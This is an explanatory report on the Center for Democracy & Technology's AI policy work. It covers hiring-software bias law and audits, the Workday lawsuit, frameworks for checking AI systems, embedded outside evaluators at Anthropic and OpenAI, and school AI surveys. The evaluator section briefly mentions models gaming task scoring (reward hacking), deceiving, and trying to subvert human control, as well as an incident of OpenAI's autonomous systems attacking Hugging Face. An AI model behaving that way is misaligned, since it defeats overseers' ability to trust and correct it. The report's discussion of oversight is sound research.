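# The Center for Democracy &amp; Technology's work on AI policy

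## What CDT is, and its civil-rights case on hiring software

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) is an American nonprofit that works on civil rights and civil liberties in digital technology. Jerry Berman founded it in 1994. Its head office is in Washington, and it has a second office, CDT Europe, in Brussels. Its chief executive, Alexandra Reeve Givens, leads a staff of lawyers, policy experts and technologists. According to *Alexandra Reeve Givens*, a short biography from Just Security, they make CDT's case to policymakers and courts and also advise technology companies on their policies and products. CDT calls itself nonpartisan. *Center for Democracy and Technology*, a critical profile from InfluenceWatch, classes it as a "Left-Wing Technology Advocacy Group" and points to its donations from large technology firms.

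Several CDT teams publish on AI, covering workers' rights, disability, privacy and schools. Since 2023, an AI Governance Lab has also studied how companies and governments should check their AI systems. CDT's publications include surveys, research reports, testimony, comments on draft rules and model legal standards.

CDT's American income in 2024 was $10.5 million, according to the unaudited figures on its *Financials* page. Foundations gave $5.8 million of this and companies gave $2.5 million, or 24%. Google and Meta each gave at least $500,000; Amazon, Apple and Microsoft each gave at least $100,000; OpenAI gave at least $50,000; and Anthropic gave at least $10,000. CDT publishes most donors' names by size of gift and says donors have "no influence or control" over its projects, priorities or research. Outsiders cannot verify that claim, and CDT has a reason to be careful with companies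 that supply about a quarter of its income. That reason is weaker in its hiring work than elsewhere. The Ford Foundation supported CDT's main 2020 report on hiring and its 2022 standards. The named donors for 2024 do not include HireVue, a vendor of video-interview software that CDT has criticized by name, or Workday, the defendant in the best-known American lawsuit over hiring software.

CDT accepts the use of AI in decisions about people, provided the systems are lawful, fit for their purpose and open to challenge by the people they affect. Critics such as Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, find this kind of regulation too restrictive. Thierer has long argued that precautionary rules on new technology do more harm by holding back innovation than they prevent. By contrast, the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, has warned that a policy built on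 audits can entrench the companies being audited. Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety focuses on the risk that advanced AI could cause human extinction, which hardly figures in CDT's work on hiring.

### The legal argument

CDT's case on hiring software rests on two ideas in American employment law. Disparate impact is discrimination shown by a rule's unequal effect on a protected group, and it doesn't require proof of intent. An employer whose test has such an effect must show that the test is related to the particular job and consistent with business necessity. Reasonable accommodation is a change to a test or job that lets a disabled person take part. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires employers to provide it unless it would cause them undue hardship.

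CDT's *Algorithm-driven Hiring Tools* (2020) applied both ideas to products then on the market. A vendor typically gives its test to employees the client considers successful, looks for answers associated with good performance, and then scores applicants on how closely they resemble those employees. One test showed a series of images and asked applicants to click "Me" or "Not Me". Another asked them to click when a red dot appeared but not a green one. Someone who cannot use a mouse, or cannot tell red from green, fails because of the test's format, regardless of the trait it is meant to measure.

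A usable test can also measure an ability the job does not need. CDT's example is a test that involves matching photographs of faces to emotions. Autistic people generally do worse at this than others, but an autistic salesperson may read a customer's mood from the situation instead. Even when an ability matters to the job, the ADA requires the employer to ask how the applicant would perform with an accommodation, such as a calculator for someone with a short memory span. CDT concludes that this individual assessment is in tension with the whole idea of mass standardized testing.

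Matthew Scherer, then CDT's senior policy counsel for workers' rights, made the argument to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination. His testimony, *Confronting the Threat of Employment Discrimination in the Algorithmic Age* (2023), was mostly about correlation. Software trained on the resumes of successful marketing specialists will miss interpersonal skills that a resume does not show. It may also rely on coincidences. CDT often cites a resume screener whose two best predictors of performance were the name Jared and having played lacrosse in high school. Scherer asked the EEOC to declare that correlation alone does not prove a test job-related. He presented this as the proper reading of existing law, but the 1978 federal guidelines on hiring tests accept a sound correlation study as one kind of proof, so the EEOC would have had to tighten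 its rules to do what he asked.

### What an impact ratio misses

New York City has run the best-known experiment in auditing hiring software. Under its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) laid down the arithmetic in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The auditor works out each group's selection rate, meaning the share of its members who pass, and divides it by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose 60 of 100 men pass a test and 42 of 100 women:

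impact ratio for women = 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70

Under a convention called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning of disparate impact. But the city's rule sets no minimum ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.70 must publish it, and Local Law 144 does not stop the employer from using the tool.

The ratio is unreliable for small groups. In one of DCWP's worked examples, 7 of 17 Native American women pass, which gives a ratio of 0.789. If one more had passed, the ratio would be about 0.90. An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these 17 women fall below that threshold.

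The calculation does not include disability. The required categories are sex, race and ethnicity, and their combinations, and adding disability would not help much. Many applicants do not disclose a disability, so the auditor would have few cases to count. Those few would include people as different as a blind applicant and one with depression, whom the same test affects differently. The ADA also protects each of them individually. Suppose 20 applicants disclose a disability and 12 of them pass, the same 60% as everyone else, which gives a ratio of 1.00. If two of the eight who failed were blind and their screen readers could not read the questions, the employer still denied those two the accessible test it owed them. According to Brookings' *The EEOC wants to make AI hiring fairer for people with disabilities*, the EEOC likewise said in its 2022 guidance on the ADA that good group statistics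 do not excuse discrimination against one disabled person.

Under the 1978 guidelines, reproduced in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), employers need not study whether a test is valid if it has no adverse impact. So if a test shows no adverse impact by sex or race, an employer may never check whether it measures anything useful, even if it shuts out disabled applicants.

This is why CDT asks for notice, accommodation and job-related tests as well as audits. Applicants need notice because they can only ask for a change to a test if they know how it works. A color-blind applicant will recognize the problem with a test that uses colored dots, but an autistic applicant may have no idea that software is scoring eye contact in a recorded interview.

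CDT got little of this in New York. In its comments on the city's draft rules, CDT (2022) asked for direct notice to candidates and a clear statement that employers must meet requests for accommodation. The final rule lets employers post the notice on a website. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the rule does not require employers to provide one. CDT also objected that the draft covered only tools that outweigh every other factor in a decision. Under that definition, a tool with 40% of the weight could be exempt because another factor had as much, while one with 15% could be covered if every other factor had less. DCWP kept the definition, but it banned auditors with a financial interest in the employer or vendor, as CDT had wanted.

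CDT had by then begun work on an alternative with five other groups, among them the American Civil Liberties Union and the American Association of People with Disabilities. Their *Civil Rights Standards for 21st Century Employment Selection Procedures* (2022) would require a licensed auditor to examine a test before its first use and at least once a year afterward, checking for every form of unlawful discrimination and for validity in each job. Employers would have to choose the least discriminatory valid method. Candidates would get a short, plain notice, an explanation of any rejection and the right to opt out of automated assessment. Vendors would share liability with employers. The standards would also ban some methods outright, including the analysis of faces, tone of voice and personality. The ban on personality analysis would affect many employers, since CDT cites a figure of 76% for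 the share of companies with more than 100 employees that use personality tests.

Experience in New York supports CDT's doubts about a narrow law. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 with posted audits and 13 with posted notices. The other employers may have been complying, because the law's definition lets employers conclude that their tools aren't covered, a loophole CDT had described. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. The state comptroller later reviewed two years of the city's enforcement and judged it "ineffective", as the law firm DLA Piper reported in *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These findings don't show whether CDT's stricter version would work better, and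 a law with more duties also needs more enforcement.

### The 2024 study of disabled test-takers

CDT's most direct evidence comes from *Screened Out* (Luria, Scherer and colleagues, 2024), a study of 17 people with disabilities, aged 18 to 59. Eleven had sought or were likely to seek hourly jobs, and six were lawyers or law students. Cognitive and vision disabilities were the most common, with seven participants each, and many participants had more than one disability. Each participant took up to eight simulated hiring tests on two commercial test-preparation sites, then gave an hour-long interview. The tests included personality and judgment questionnaires, games, an emotion-recognition test and a video interview in which software analyzed facial expressions.

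Nine of the 17 participants could not complete at least one test because of their disability, and seven more scored below the fifth percentile on at least one. The worst results were on an arithmetic game with moving graphics, which seven people could not finish and nine more finished with scores below the fifth percentile. Most of the blind and low-vision participants reported that their screen readers could not interpret the tests. One site offered 25% extra time, and the other offered no specific accommodation. The video software labeled 40% of the recorded expressions "neutral" and 18% "angry", and it detected a "happy" face in only one of the 14 people who completed the interview. One participant, who had facial reconstruction surgery after a shotgun wound, said they could not really smile or frown.

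In the interviews, most participants called the tests discriminatory and a poor measure of their skills. A lawyer who scored in the fourth percentile on one game noted that they still took depositions and argued motions. Many also thought they could not complete the tests without revealing a disability, which employers may not ask about before a conditional job offer. Some did like being able to take tests at home and in their own time.

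This is strong evidence of access barriers, since a question that a screen reader cannot read is a defect however many people it affects. The scores are harder to interpret. In an ordinary group of 17, one would expect about one person to score below the fifth percentile on a given test, so nine is remarkable. But the percentiles depend on whom the sites used for comparison, and visitors to a test-preparation site may well have practiced. Luria and colleagues had no comparison group without disabilities, and they acknowledge they could not confirm that employers use the same versions of the tests. The participants suspected that some employers use such tests to exclude disabled people on purpose, but this is unconfirmed.

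### The opposing case

Defenders of hiring software point out that human recruiters are biased too, and say that a program at least applies the same rule to everybody. CDT replies that people design the program and train it on past decisions, so it can inherit their bias. It adds that one commercial product reaches far more applicants than any recruiter, and that managers may not think to review a computer's record as they would a recruiter's. Scherer called the evidence that the software is less biased "generally incomplete at best".

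All this shows that software can be as unfair as a recruiter and do more damage. Showing that it is worse on average would require putting the same applicants through both methods, which neither the 2020 report nor the 2024 study does. The Standards have a related weakness, because they cover computer tests and even paper tests with a fixed scoring key, but not a manager's unstructured judgment. An employer could avoid the audits by going back to informal interviews, where personal bias is least constrained.

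CDT's audits would also cost much more than New York's, because the auditor would have to study each job separately and look for fairer alternatives. CDT argues that savings and efficiency do not legally amount to business necessity. To address the cost in practice, it would make vendors share the duty and exempt in-house tests that assess fewer than 100 workers a year. This settles who should pay, but not whether a mid-sized employer would find the software worth keeping.

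### Federal retreat and *Mobley v. Workday*

Since 2025 the federal government has largely withdrawn from this field. In January 2025 the EEOC removed from its website *Select Issues* (2023), its guidance on how to check hiring software for disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritize enforcing disparate-impact liability. The order did not change the statutes, so applicants can still sue, and the duty of reasonable accommodation does not depend on disparate impact. Some states have instead tightened their rules. Since October 1, 2026, employers in Connecticut can no longer use AI as a defense against a discrimination claim (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

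With federal agencies staying out, a private lawsuit has become the main test of the law. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him on all three grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California gave preliminary approval to a collective action on age discrimination, and more than 15,000 people have since joined it. In June 2026 the court refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). The plaintiffs now also want nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability.

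Workday asked Judge Lin on November 10, 2026 to refuse to certify those classes and to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday describes itself as a vendor that made none of the hiring decisions. More than 11,500 organizations use its software, and each decides which features to switch on and how to configure them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the collective. The hearing is on March 9, 2027. If the judge breaks up the collective, its members will have to sue individually over their age claims. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

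The dispute over whether rejected applicants can sue as a group is awkward for CDT. CDT insists on judging a hiring test job by job and, for disabled applicants, person by person. Workday makes a similar point about the variety of jobs and settings to argue that applicants cannot sue together. Few rejected applicants could afford to sue alone, and most never learn how the software scored them. The individual rights that CDT defends may therefore do little for applicants unless they can sue together or get the kind of disclosure that CDT failed to win in New York.

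## How the AI Governance Lab says AI companies should be checked

CDT's AI Governance Lab works on what different checks can show about an AI system and who has to carry them out. This is a broader question than the one addressed by New York's law on hiring software, which reduces checking to a single ratio. CDT announced the Lab in October 2023, a week before President Biden's executive order on AI. The Lab was meant to work directly with AI companies, support public-interest advocates and guide policymakers on standards.

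Miranda Bogen, the Lab's founding director, had worked on fairness and AI policy at Meta, and Kevin Bankston, its senior adviser, had been Meta's AI policy director. Bankston told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he had learned at Meta how best to support employees who argue for AI ethics and have to change their leaders' minds. Bogen thought most people could agree on high-level principles, and she wanted to move the debate to the details of carrying them out. The Lab's early advisers included Deb Raji, who researches AI audits, and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *CDT AI Governance Leadership Team and Lab Advisory Committee*.

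### Goals, scopes and degrees of independence

The Lab's main work on the subject is the report *Assessing AI*. In it, Bogen (2025) argues that people use words like "audit", "evaluation" and "impact assessment" interchangeably and so lose sight of what a check is for. She identifies four purposes. A check can inform, by finding out how a system behaves and what might go wrong. It can evaluate, by judging whether the system or its safeguards are good enough. It can communicate, by making the results clear to customers, regulators or the public. It can also change what a company does, for instance by keeping a failing product off the market or by giving injured people evidence for a lawsuit.

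Bogen's example of the confusion is red-teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to draw out bad behavior. To discover unknown harms, a company needs a wide mix of testers who are free to use the system as real people would, while to check whether a known safeguard works, it needs specialists who know the behavior they are trying to trigger, and perhaps a fixed protocol for counting how often they succeed. A company that announces it has "red-teamed" its model has therefore told the public very little. Bogen adds that red-teaming fixes nothing unless the company acts on the findings.

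Bogen places each check on two scales. Scope of inquiry is how broad the examiner's question about the system is. Degree of independence is how little the company controls the check and its publication. Both scales are continuous, but she divides scope into four rough bands.

| Scope | What the examiner does | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Looks for any harm, including harms nobody has listed | Interviews with affected communities | Nobody can tell when the search is complete, and a company can steer it away from awkward topics |
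| Structured | Works through a set list of harms or rights | A human rights impact assessment | Harms missing from the list escape notice |
| Focused | Studies one harm by several methods, or compares a company's procedures with a requirement | A study of a system's effect on elections | Methods vary, so a thin study can pass for a thorough one |
| Specific | Measures one thing against a benchmark or requirement | The impact ratio for a hiring test | The number may not capture the harm that matters |

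Broad inquiry finds things that no benchmark would. In one open-ended study of an AI system in a hospital, developers and social scientists learned how much the system depended on the nurses who interpreted its recommendations and passed them on. But critics can dismiss such work as unrigorous, and a company that finds little may use that to justify launching. A list of problems to check for makes it easier to divide the work and compare companies. A public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference used 21 categories, from bad math to political misinformation. Bogen worries that a company will treat such a list as the limit of its responsibility.

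A specific test gives a company something definite to fix. The Gender Shades study compared the error rates of face-analysis products across gender and skin tone, and three major providers then substantially reduced the gaps. But even a narrow test can fail when the parties disagree about method. The lender Upstart and an outside monitor tried to determine whether an equally accurate lending model with less disparate impact existed, but they couldn't agree on how to treat statistical uncertainty in the measurements. Tests of chatbots have further problems, because a small change in wording can alter the answer and the test questions may already be in the training data. Bogen recommends that examiners decide what result would be unacceptable before they run a test, since a company can otherwise explain away a bad result.

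The least independent kind of check is one a company runs on itself. Its staff know the system, can talk candidly to the people who built it and can test it before launch. But they depend on managers for time, money and permission to share results. The company may pick tests it expects to pass, and its lawyers may resist written records that a court could later demand.

Moderate independence usually means an outside examiner with a contract. Bogen compares two audits of hiring software to show how much the contract matters. HireVue, the video-interview vendor, hired the auditing company ORCAA. HireVue made readers accept a legal agreement before they could see the report, which contained no information about how much HireVue had influenced its wording. Pymetrics, another vendor, was audited by academics. It gave their university a research grant and paid it before they delivered their results.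 The academics published the contract and budget. Pymetrics could remove proprietary information, but the contract did not count the audit's findings as proprietary. Other scholars still criticized the apparent conflict of interest.

Journalists, academics and advocacy groups are the most independent but usually have the least access. They often see only a released product and its outputs. A system can pass a statistical test for bias while relying on stereotypes that its outputs do not reveal, and the company can update it without outsiders noticing.

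Bogen also describes a case in which an examiner had both access and independence. To settle a federal case over discriminatory housing advertisements, Meta agreed to have an outside reviewer check every quarter whether it was meeting negotiated metrics. The government could object to Meta's choice of reviewer, the settlement listed the information Meta had to supply, and either side could take disputes to the court.

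Bogen concludes that no single scope or degree of independence can serve all four goals. The cases support this, but she chose them to illustrate the grid, and they do not test whether companies behave better when policymakers follow it. The grid also does not specify how much checking is enough, so a company could run one check of each kind, do all of them badly and still claim to have covered the grid.

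### The data an examiner needs

Much of the Lab's other work deals with practical obstacles to these checks. Calculating an impact ratio by race requires knowing each applicant's race. Many companies do not collect this information, and a company can avoid a bias test by never collecting it. A company that does collect it creates a sensitive record that it could leak or misuse. Bogen addressed this conflict between testing for bias and protecting privacy in *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (May 2024).

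Amy Winecoff, who contributed to *Assessing AI*, wrote a companion brief on hypothesis testing, the statistical method for judging whether a difference is likely to be due to more than chance. New York's rule does not require such a test. In earlier work, Winecoff and Bogen warned that measurements of a model in isolation are often only weakly connected to the harm it causes in use. Gabriel Nicholas, a research fellow at the Lab, has argued for giving independent researchers access to data on how people use AI.

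In 2025 the Lab and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published a report on AI assurance, which means verifying that AI works as intended. CDT's *A Leading Source of Public Interest Expertise* says the Lab wants more visibility into safety training, including companies' model specifications, training data and evaluations. The Lab has also published work on documentation (2024) and on the privacy of chatbots that remember past conversations, as well as a playbook called *Principled Practice* (2025). In January 2026 it published *Risky Business*, on AI companies' revenue incentives, and a study with Brookings of the Hiroshima framework, under which companies voluntarily report how they manage AI risks.

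### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 two leading AI companies let outside evaluators into their offices. *Assessing AI* came out almost two years before these programs, so any placement of them on its grid uses Bogen's criteria but is not CDT's own assessment.

Evaluators argue that they should work inside AI companies because risks arise long before the public sees a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face. Apollo, a safety research group, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators also need to see the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers all its internal uses.

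On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a six-member team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models. Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions of sensitive material. Bogen had put METR's earlier work with AI companies at the low end of her independence scale, noting that METR itself had warned against treating that work as meaningful oversight. The new terms move METR up to moderate on that scale, because it now publishes its own risk assessments but Anthropic still decides whether to give it access.

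METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a focused inquiry into how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, is a good test of the value of that independence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it.

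METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR did most of this work before the October announcement, so the terms may differ from those of the new arrangement.

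The chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not provide the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The risk of helping competitors is a reasonable reason not to publish the evidence, but a weaker one for withholding it from a parliamentary committee that might have read it in confidence.

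OpenAI's program is narrower. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope, and OpenAI can ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described a four-month project for six Apollo staff on whether models try to subvert human control, including during training and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task. Both projects are focused and moderately independent.

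In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the program did not meet that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such programs exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

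Bogen's grid helps explain why access to staff matters. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots", which is the purpose of exploratory inquiry. Assessors limited to agreed questions and approved contacts can answer those questions well and still miss a danger that nobody thought to put in the contract.

### Whether voluntary checks change companies

OpenAI presents its pilot as a way to develop good practice where no standards exist. This has some merit, because a law requiring a test nobody knew how to run would achieve little. Voluntary work also draws on people who understand the systems. Bogen says self-assessment prompts companies to reflect and produces records that outsiders can later examine. She notes that even advocates of strict rules want companies to assess themselves before launch, but as a legal requirement. Gender Shades is the best evidence in her report that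 publicity can change products without a legal order.

The case for binding duties starts with research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, cited by Bogen, which found that companies often fail to act on negative results from their own evaluations. The embedded programs also raise concerns about company control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

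Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the examiners that governments place in large banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, rejected the comparison. She told CNBC, as reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), that bank examiners can halt a line of business, limit growth or force out managers, and can close a bank in extreme cases. The embedded evaluators can only investigate and report. Hill thinks the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department if a company picks its evaluators, controls what they see and may ignore their conclusions.

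Funding raises a similar difficulty. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, yet it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Bogen also recommends public money for independent examiners. She considers an examiner less independent if it wants a long-term relationship with the company. That standard applies to the Lab too, because it works directly with AI companies and CDT takes donations from Anthropic and OpenAI.

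Binding rules also have a mixed record. New York's law is compulsory, but few employers have posted audits under it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo annual independent audits. Bogen doubts these audits will prompt the right fixes while the law leaves unclear how platforms should address particular risks. Hill concedes that bank examiners failed to prevent major collapses, that critics often accuse them of growing too close to the banks, and that constant supervision favors large firms that can absorb the cost.

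Publicity worked in Gender Shades partly because outsiders could test the products and compare named companies. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's study, and no other company has to undergo the same one. Solaiman, the Lab's early adviser, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. The best evidence for voluntary disclosure therefore comes from products already on sale, and it applies poorly to unreleased models, where the company decides who may examine them.

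The case for a legal duty is therefore stronger for access and publication than for pass marks. A law could guarantee evaluators' contact with staff and let a regulator read the evidence a company redacts, without first deciding what counts as a safe model. Pass marks are harder because they require agreement on method, which Upstart and its monitor could not reach even for lending. Meta's settlement included both guaranteed access and agreed metrics, but getting them took a federal lawsuit, and the settlement covered only one advertising system.

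## What CDT's school surveys show about students and AI

CDT's Equity in Civic Technology team, directed by Elizabeth Laird, has run national surveys about technology in schools since 2020. By the summer of 2025 it had polled teachers eight times, parents seven times and students five times, on subjects such as data privacy, software that monitors students' screens and, more recently, AI. The share of teachers who said their school generally permitted AI in class rose from 36% in the 2023–24 school year to 46% in 2024–25, according to the news site MeriTalk SLG.

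In *Hand in Hand*, Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025) reported the results for 2024–25. Between June and August 2025 they surveyed 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12, 806 teachers of grades 6 to 12 and 1,018 parents of children in those grades, all online. CDT set quotas to make each group resemble its national counterpart, then weighted the answers on key demographics. A random sample of 1,000 people would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, but that margin can't be assumed for a quota sample. The press was still citing the survey figures the following June, for instance in GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026).

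### What students and teachers reported

Among the students surveyed, 86% had used AI, 73% had used it for personal reasons, and 50% had used it for school. Of the teachers surveyed, 85% had used AI in class, and 69% agreed that AI tools help them improve their teaching methods. More than half of teachers (55%) agreed that AI gives them more time to deal directly with students, but 71% said that students' use of AI had given them the extra burden of working out whether students had done their own work.

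Half of the students agreed that using AI in class makes them feel less connected to their teacher, and 38% would rather work with AI than with a teacher when they don't understand something. One possible explanation comes from Beck Tench, co-founder of Harvard's Center for Digital Thriving, who said in ABC News' *New report looks at how AI is impacting trust* (2026) that students now ask chatbots the questions they would once have asked in class, so teachers have a harder time knowing what their students understand. CDT's evidence is weaker because it asked students to agree or disagree with a ready-made statement about AI's effect and did not measure whether they were closer to their teachers before.

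Special education teachers increasingly use AI to prepare plans for disabled students. An individualized education program (IEP) sets out specially designed teaching, and a 504 plan lists the accommodations a student needs to take part in school. Of the 275 licensed special education teachers in the survey, 57% had used AI for these plans, up from 39% a year earlier. The share who had AI write a whole plan rose from 8% to 15%. Part of the increase may come from a change in the question, which covered ChatGPT and other generative AI in 2024 and AI in general in 2025. Nearly two thirds of students with such plans, and of parents whose children have them, thought this use of AI was a good idea. Laird and colleagues warn that it could break disability law, because a plan has to fit the individual child, and privacy law, because a teacher who pastes a student's records into a chatbot may be giving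 them to a company.

CDT also asked about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. It found that 36% of students had heard of one that depicted someone connected with their school, and 12% had heard of a sexually explicit one. These figures reflect how widely news of incidents spreads as well as how often they happen, since a whole school can hear about a single case. Only 21% of teachers said their school or district had shared a policy on explicit deepfakes with them.

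Schools have done little to prepare teachers for students' personal use of AI. In the survey, 48% of teachers had received some training on AI, but only 11% had learned how to respond if they suspect that a student's AI use is harming the student's well-being. This is one of the survey's more dependable findings because the teachers were reporting their own training.

### Are one in five students dating AI?

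The results that got the most attention are about students using chatbots for companionship. CDT asked students whether "they or a friend" had held back-and-forth conversations with AI for various purposes during the school year. Having a friend or companion, getting mental health support, and escaping from real life each drew a yes from 42% of students, and 19% said yes for having a romantic relationship. The wording may make it easier to report something embarrassing, but it also makes it impossible to tell how many students were talking about themselves.

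CDT asked students about their friends' use of AI as well as their own, but several outlets left out the friends. mitú's *One in Five Teens Admit to Dating An AI Chatbot* also said that 46% of students knew somebody who had a romantic relationship with AI, a figure that does not appear in CDT's report. Newser's *High-School Kids Are Dating AI Now* (2025) mentioned friends when reporting the romance figure but presented the 42% as students' own use. The full headline of Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship*, an NPR story, adds "or knows someone who has". This is close to the subheading of CDT's own press release, which loosened "a friend" to "someone they know". ExcelinEd's *Safeguarding Students from AI Companions* (2025), a brief from an education policy group, also left out friends when it stated that 42% of students seek mental health support from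 AI even when using educational tools. CDT had asked about any AI tool, in or out of school.

A simple calculation shows how much the friend matters. Suppose a share *p* of students has had a romantic relationship with AI, and each student answers for themselves and *k* friends, whose behavior is independent. A student answers no only if none of these *k* + 1 people has done it, so

share answering yes = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k* + 1)

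If each student answers for themselves and one friend, 19% answering yes means that (1 − *p*)² = 0.81, so *p*, the share of students for whom the answer is yes individually, is 10%. If they answer for themselves and three friends, *p* is about 5%. By the same arithmetic, the 42% for companionship corresponds to about 24% of students with one friend and 13% with three.

Friends resemble one another, which raises the implied figure. If friends always behaved alike, *p* would be the full 19%. Students may also not know about a friend's chatbot romance, which would again mean that *p* is higher than calculated. Rumors would mean that it is lower, since a dozen classmates can answer yes because of one much-discussed student, and some of the stories will be false.

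For *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), the children's media group Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. It asked them only about themselves, which makes the results a useful check on CDT's. Eight percent said they used AI companions for romantic or flirtatious interactions, which is between the two estimates above. But flirting is a looser category than a relationship, and the question covered only companions, while CDT's covered any AI. Only 9% used a companion as a friend or best friend, well below what CDT's 42% implies. Even these numbers may be a little high. Michael Robb of Common Sense Media acknowledged to Education Week (2025) that confusion over what counts as a companion might have inflated its usage figures somewhat, but he thought that many children were probably still using companions.

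The share of high school students who have had something like a romance with a chatbot is probably closer to one in ten than one in five, which would still be two or three students in a class of 25.

### Does AI in schools cause the harm?

CDT's main claim is that risks to students rise with schools' use of AI. Laird and colleagues gave students a list of six ways in which their school might use AI and grouped them by how many they reported. The share who said that they or a friend had had a romantic relationship with AI was 9% among students who reported none or one, 16% among those who reported two or three, and 32% among those who reported four or more. The shares for companionship, mental health support and escape each rose from about a quarter to about 60%. Each group had around 340 students, so chance does not plausibly explain gaps this large.

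There are other explanations. The same student reported both the school's use of AI and the conversations with chatbots. A student keen on chatbots will notice AI in lessons more readily and probably has friends with the same interest, so two classmates could end up in different groups. Schools also differ in ways that have nothing to do with AI policy. For instance, 81% of parents with household incomes of $100,000 or more said their child had used AI, compared with 58% of those with incomes below $50,000.

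Survey researchers also worry about respondents who say yes to nearly everything. These respondents would report many school uses of AI and many troubling conversations, so the two would correlate even if neither affected the other. The students' answers somewhat fit this pattern. Yes answers rise with reported school uses on almost every item, including some with no obvious link to teaching. For example, the share who had heard of a deepfake at their school rises from 16% to 61%. Yes-saying cannot explain everything, at least among teachers, because those who used AI most were less likely to agree that it distracts from learning than those who used it least (33% against 50%). The trend over time provides little support for CDT's claim, since the share of students who had heard of a deepfake at school fell from 40% to 36% in the year when many more schools began to permit AI.

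CDT describes the link between AI use and harm to students in different ways. The introduction to *Hand in Hand* calls AI use "correlated with heightened risks", but then says that these risks "increase the more that a school uses AI". The press release says that AI in the classroom is "having negative effects on students". Laird told GovTech that increased use in schools goes along with "seeing that affect real-life relationships". The same article reported that 56% of students feel less connected to their teachers, but that figure is for the heaviest-use group only.

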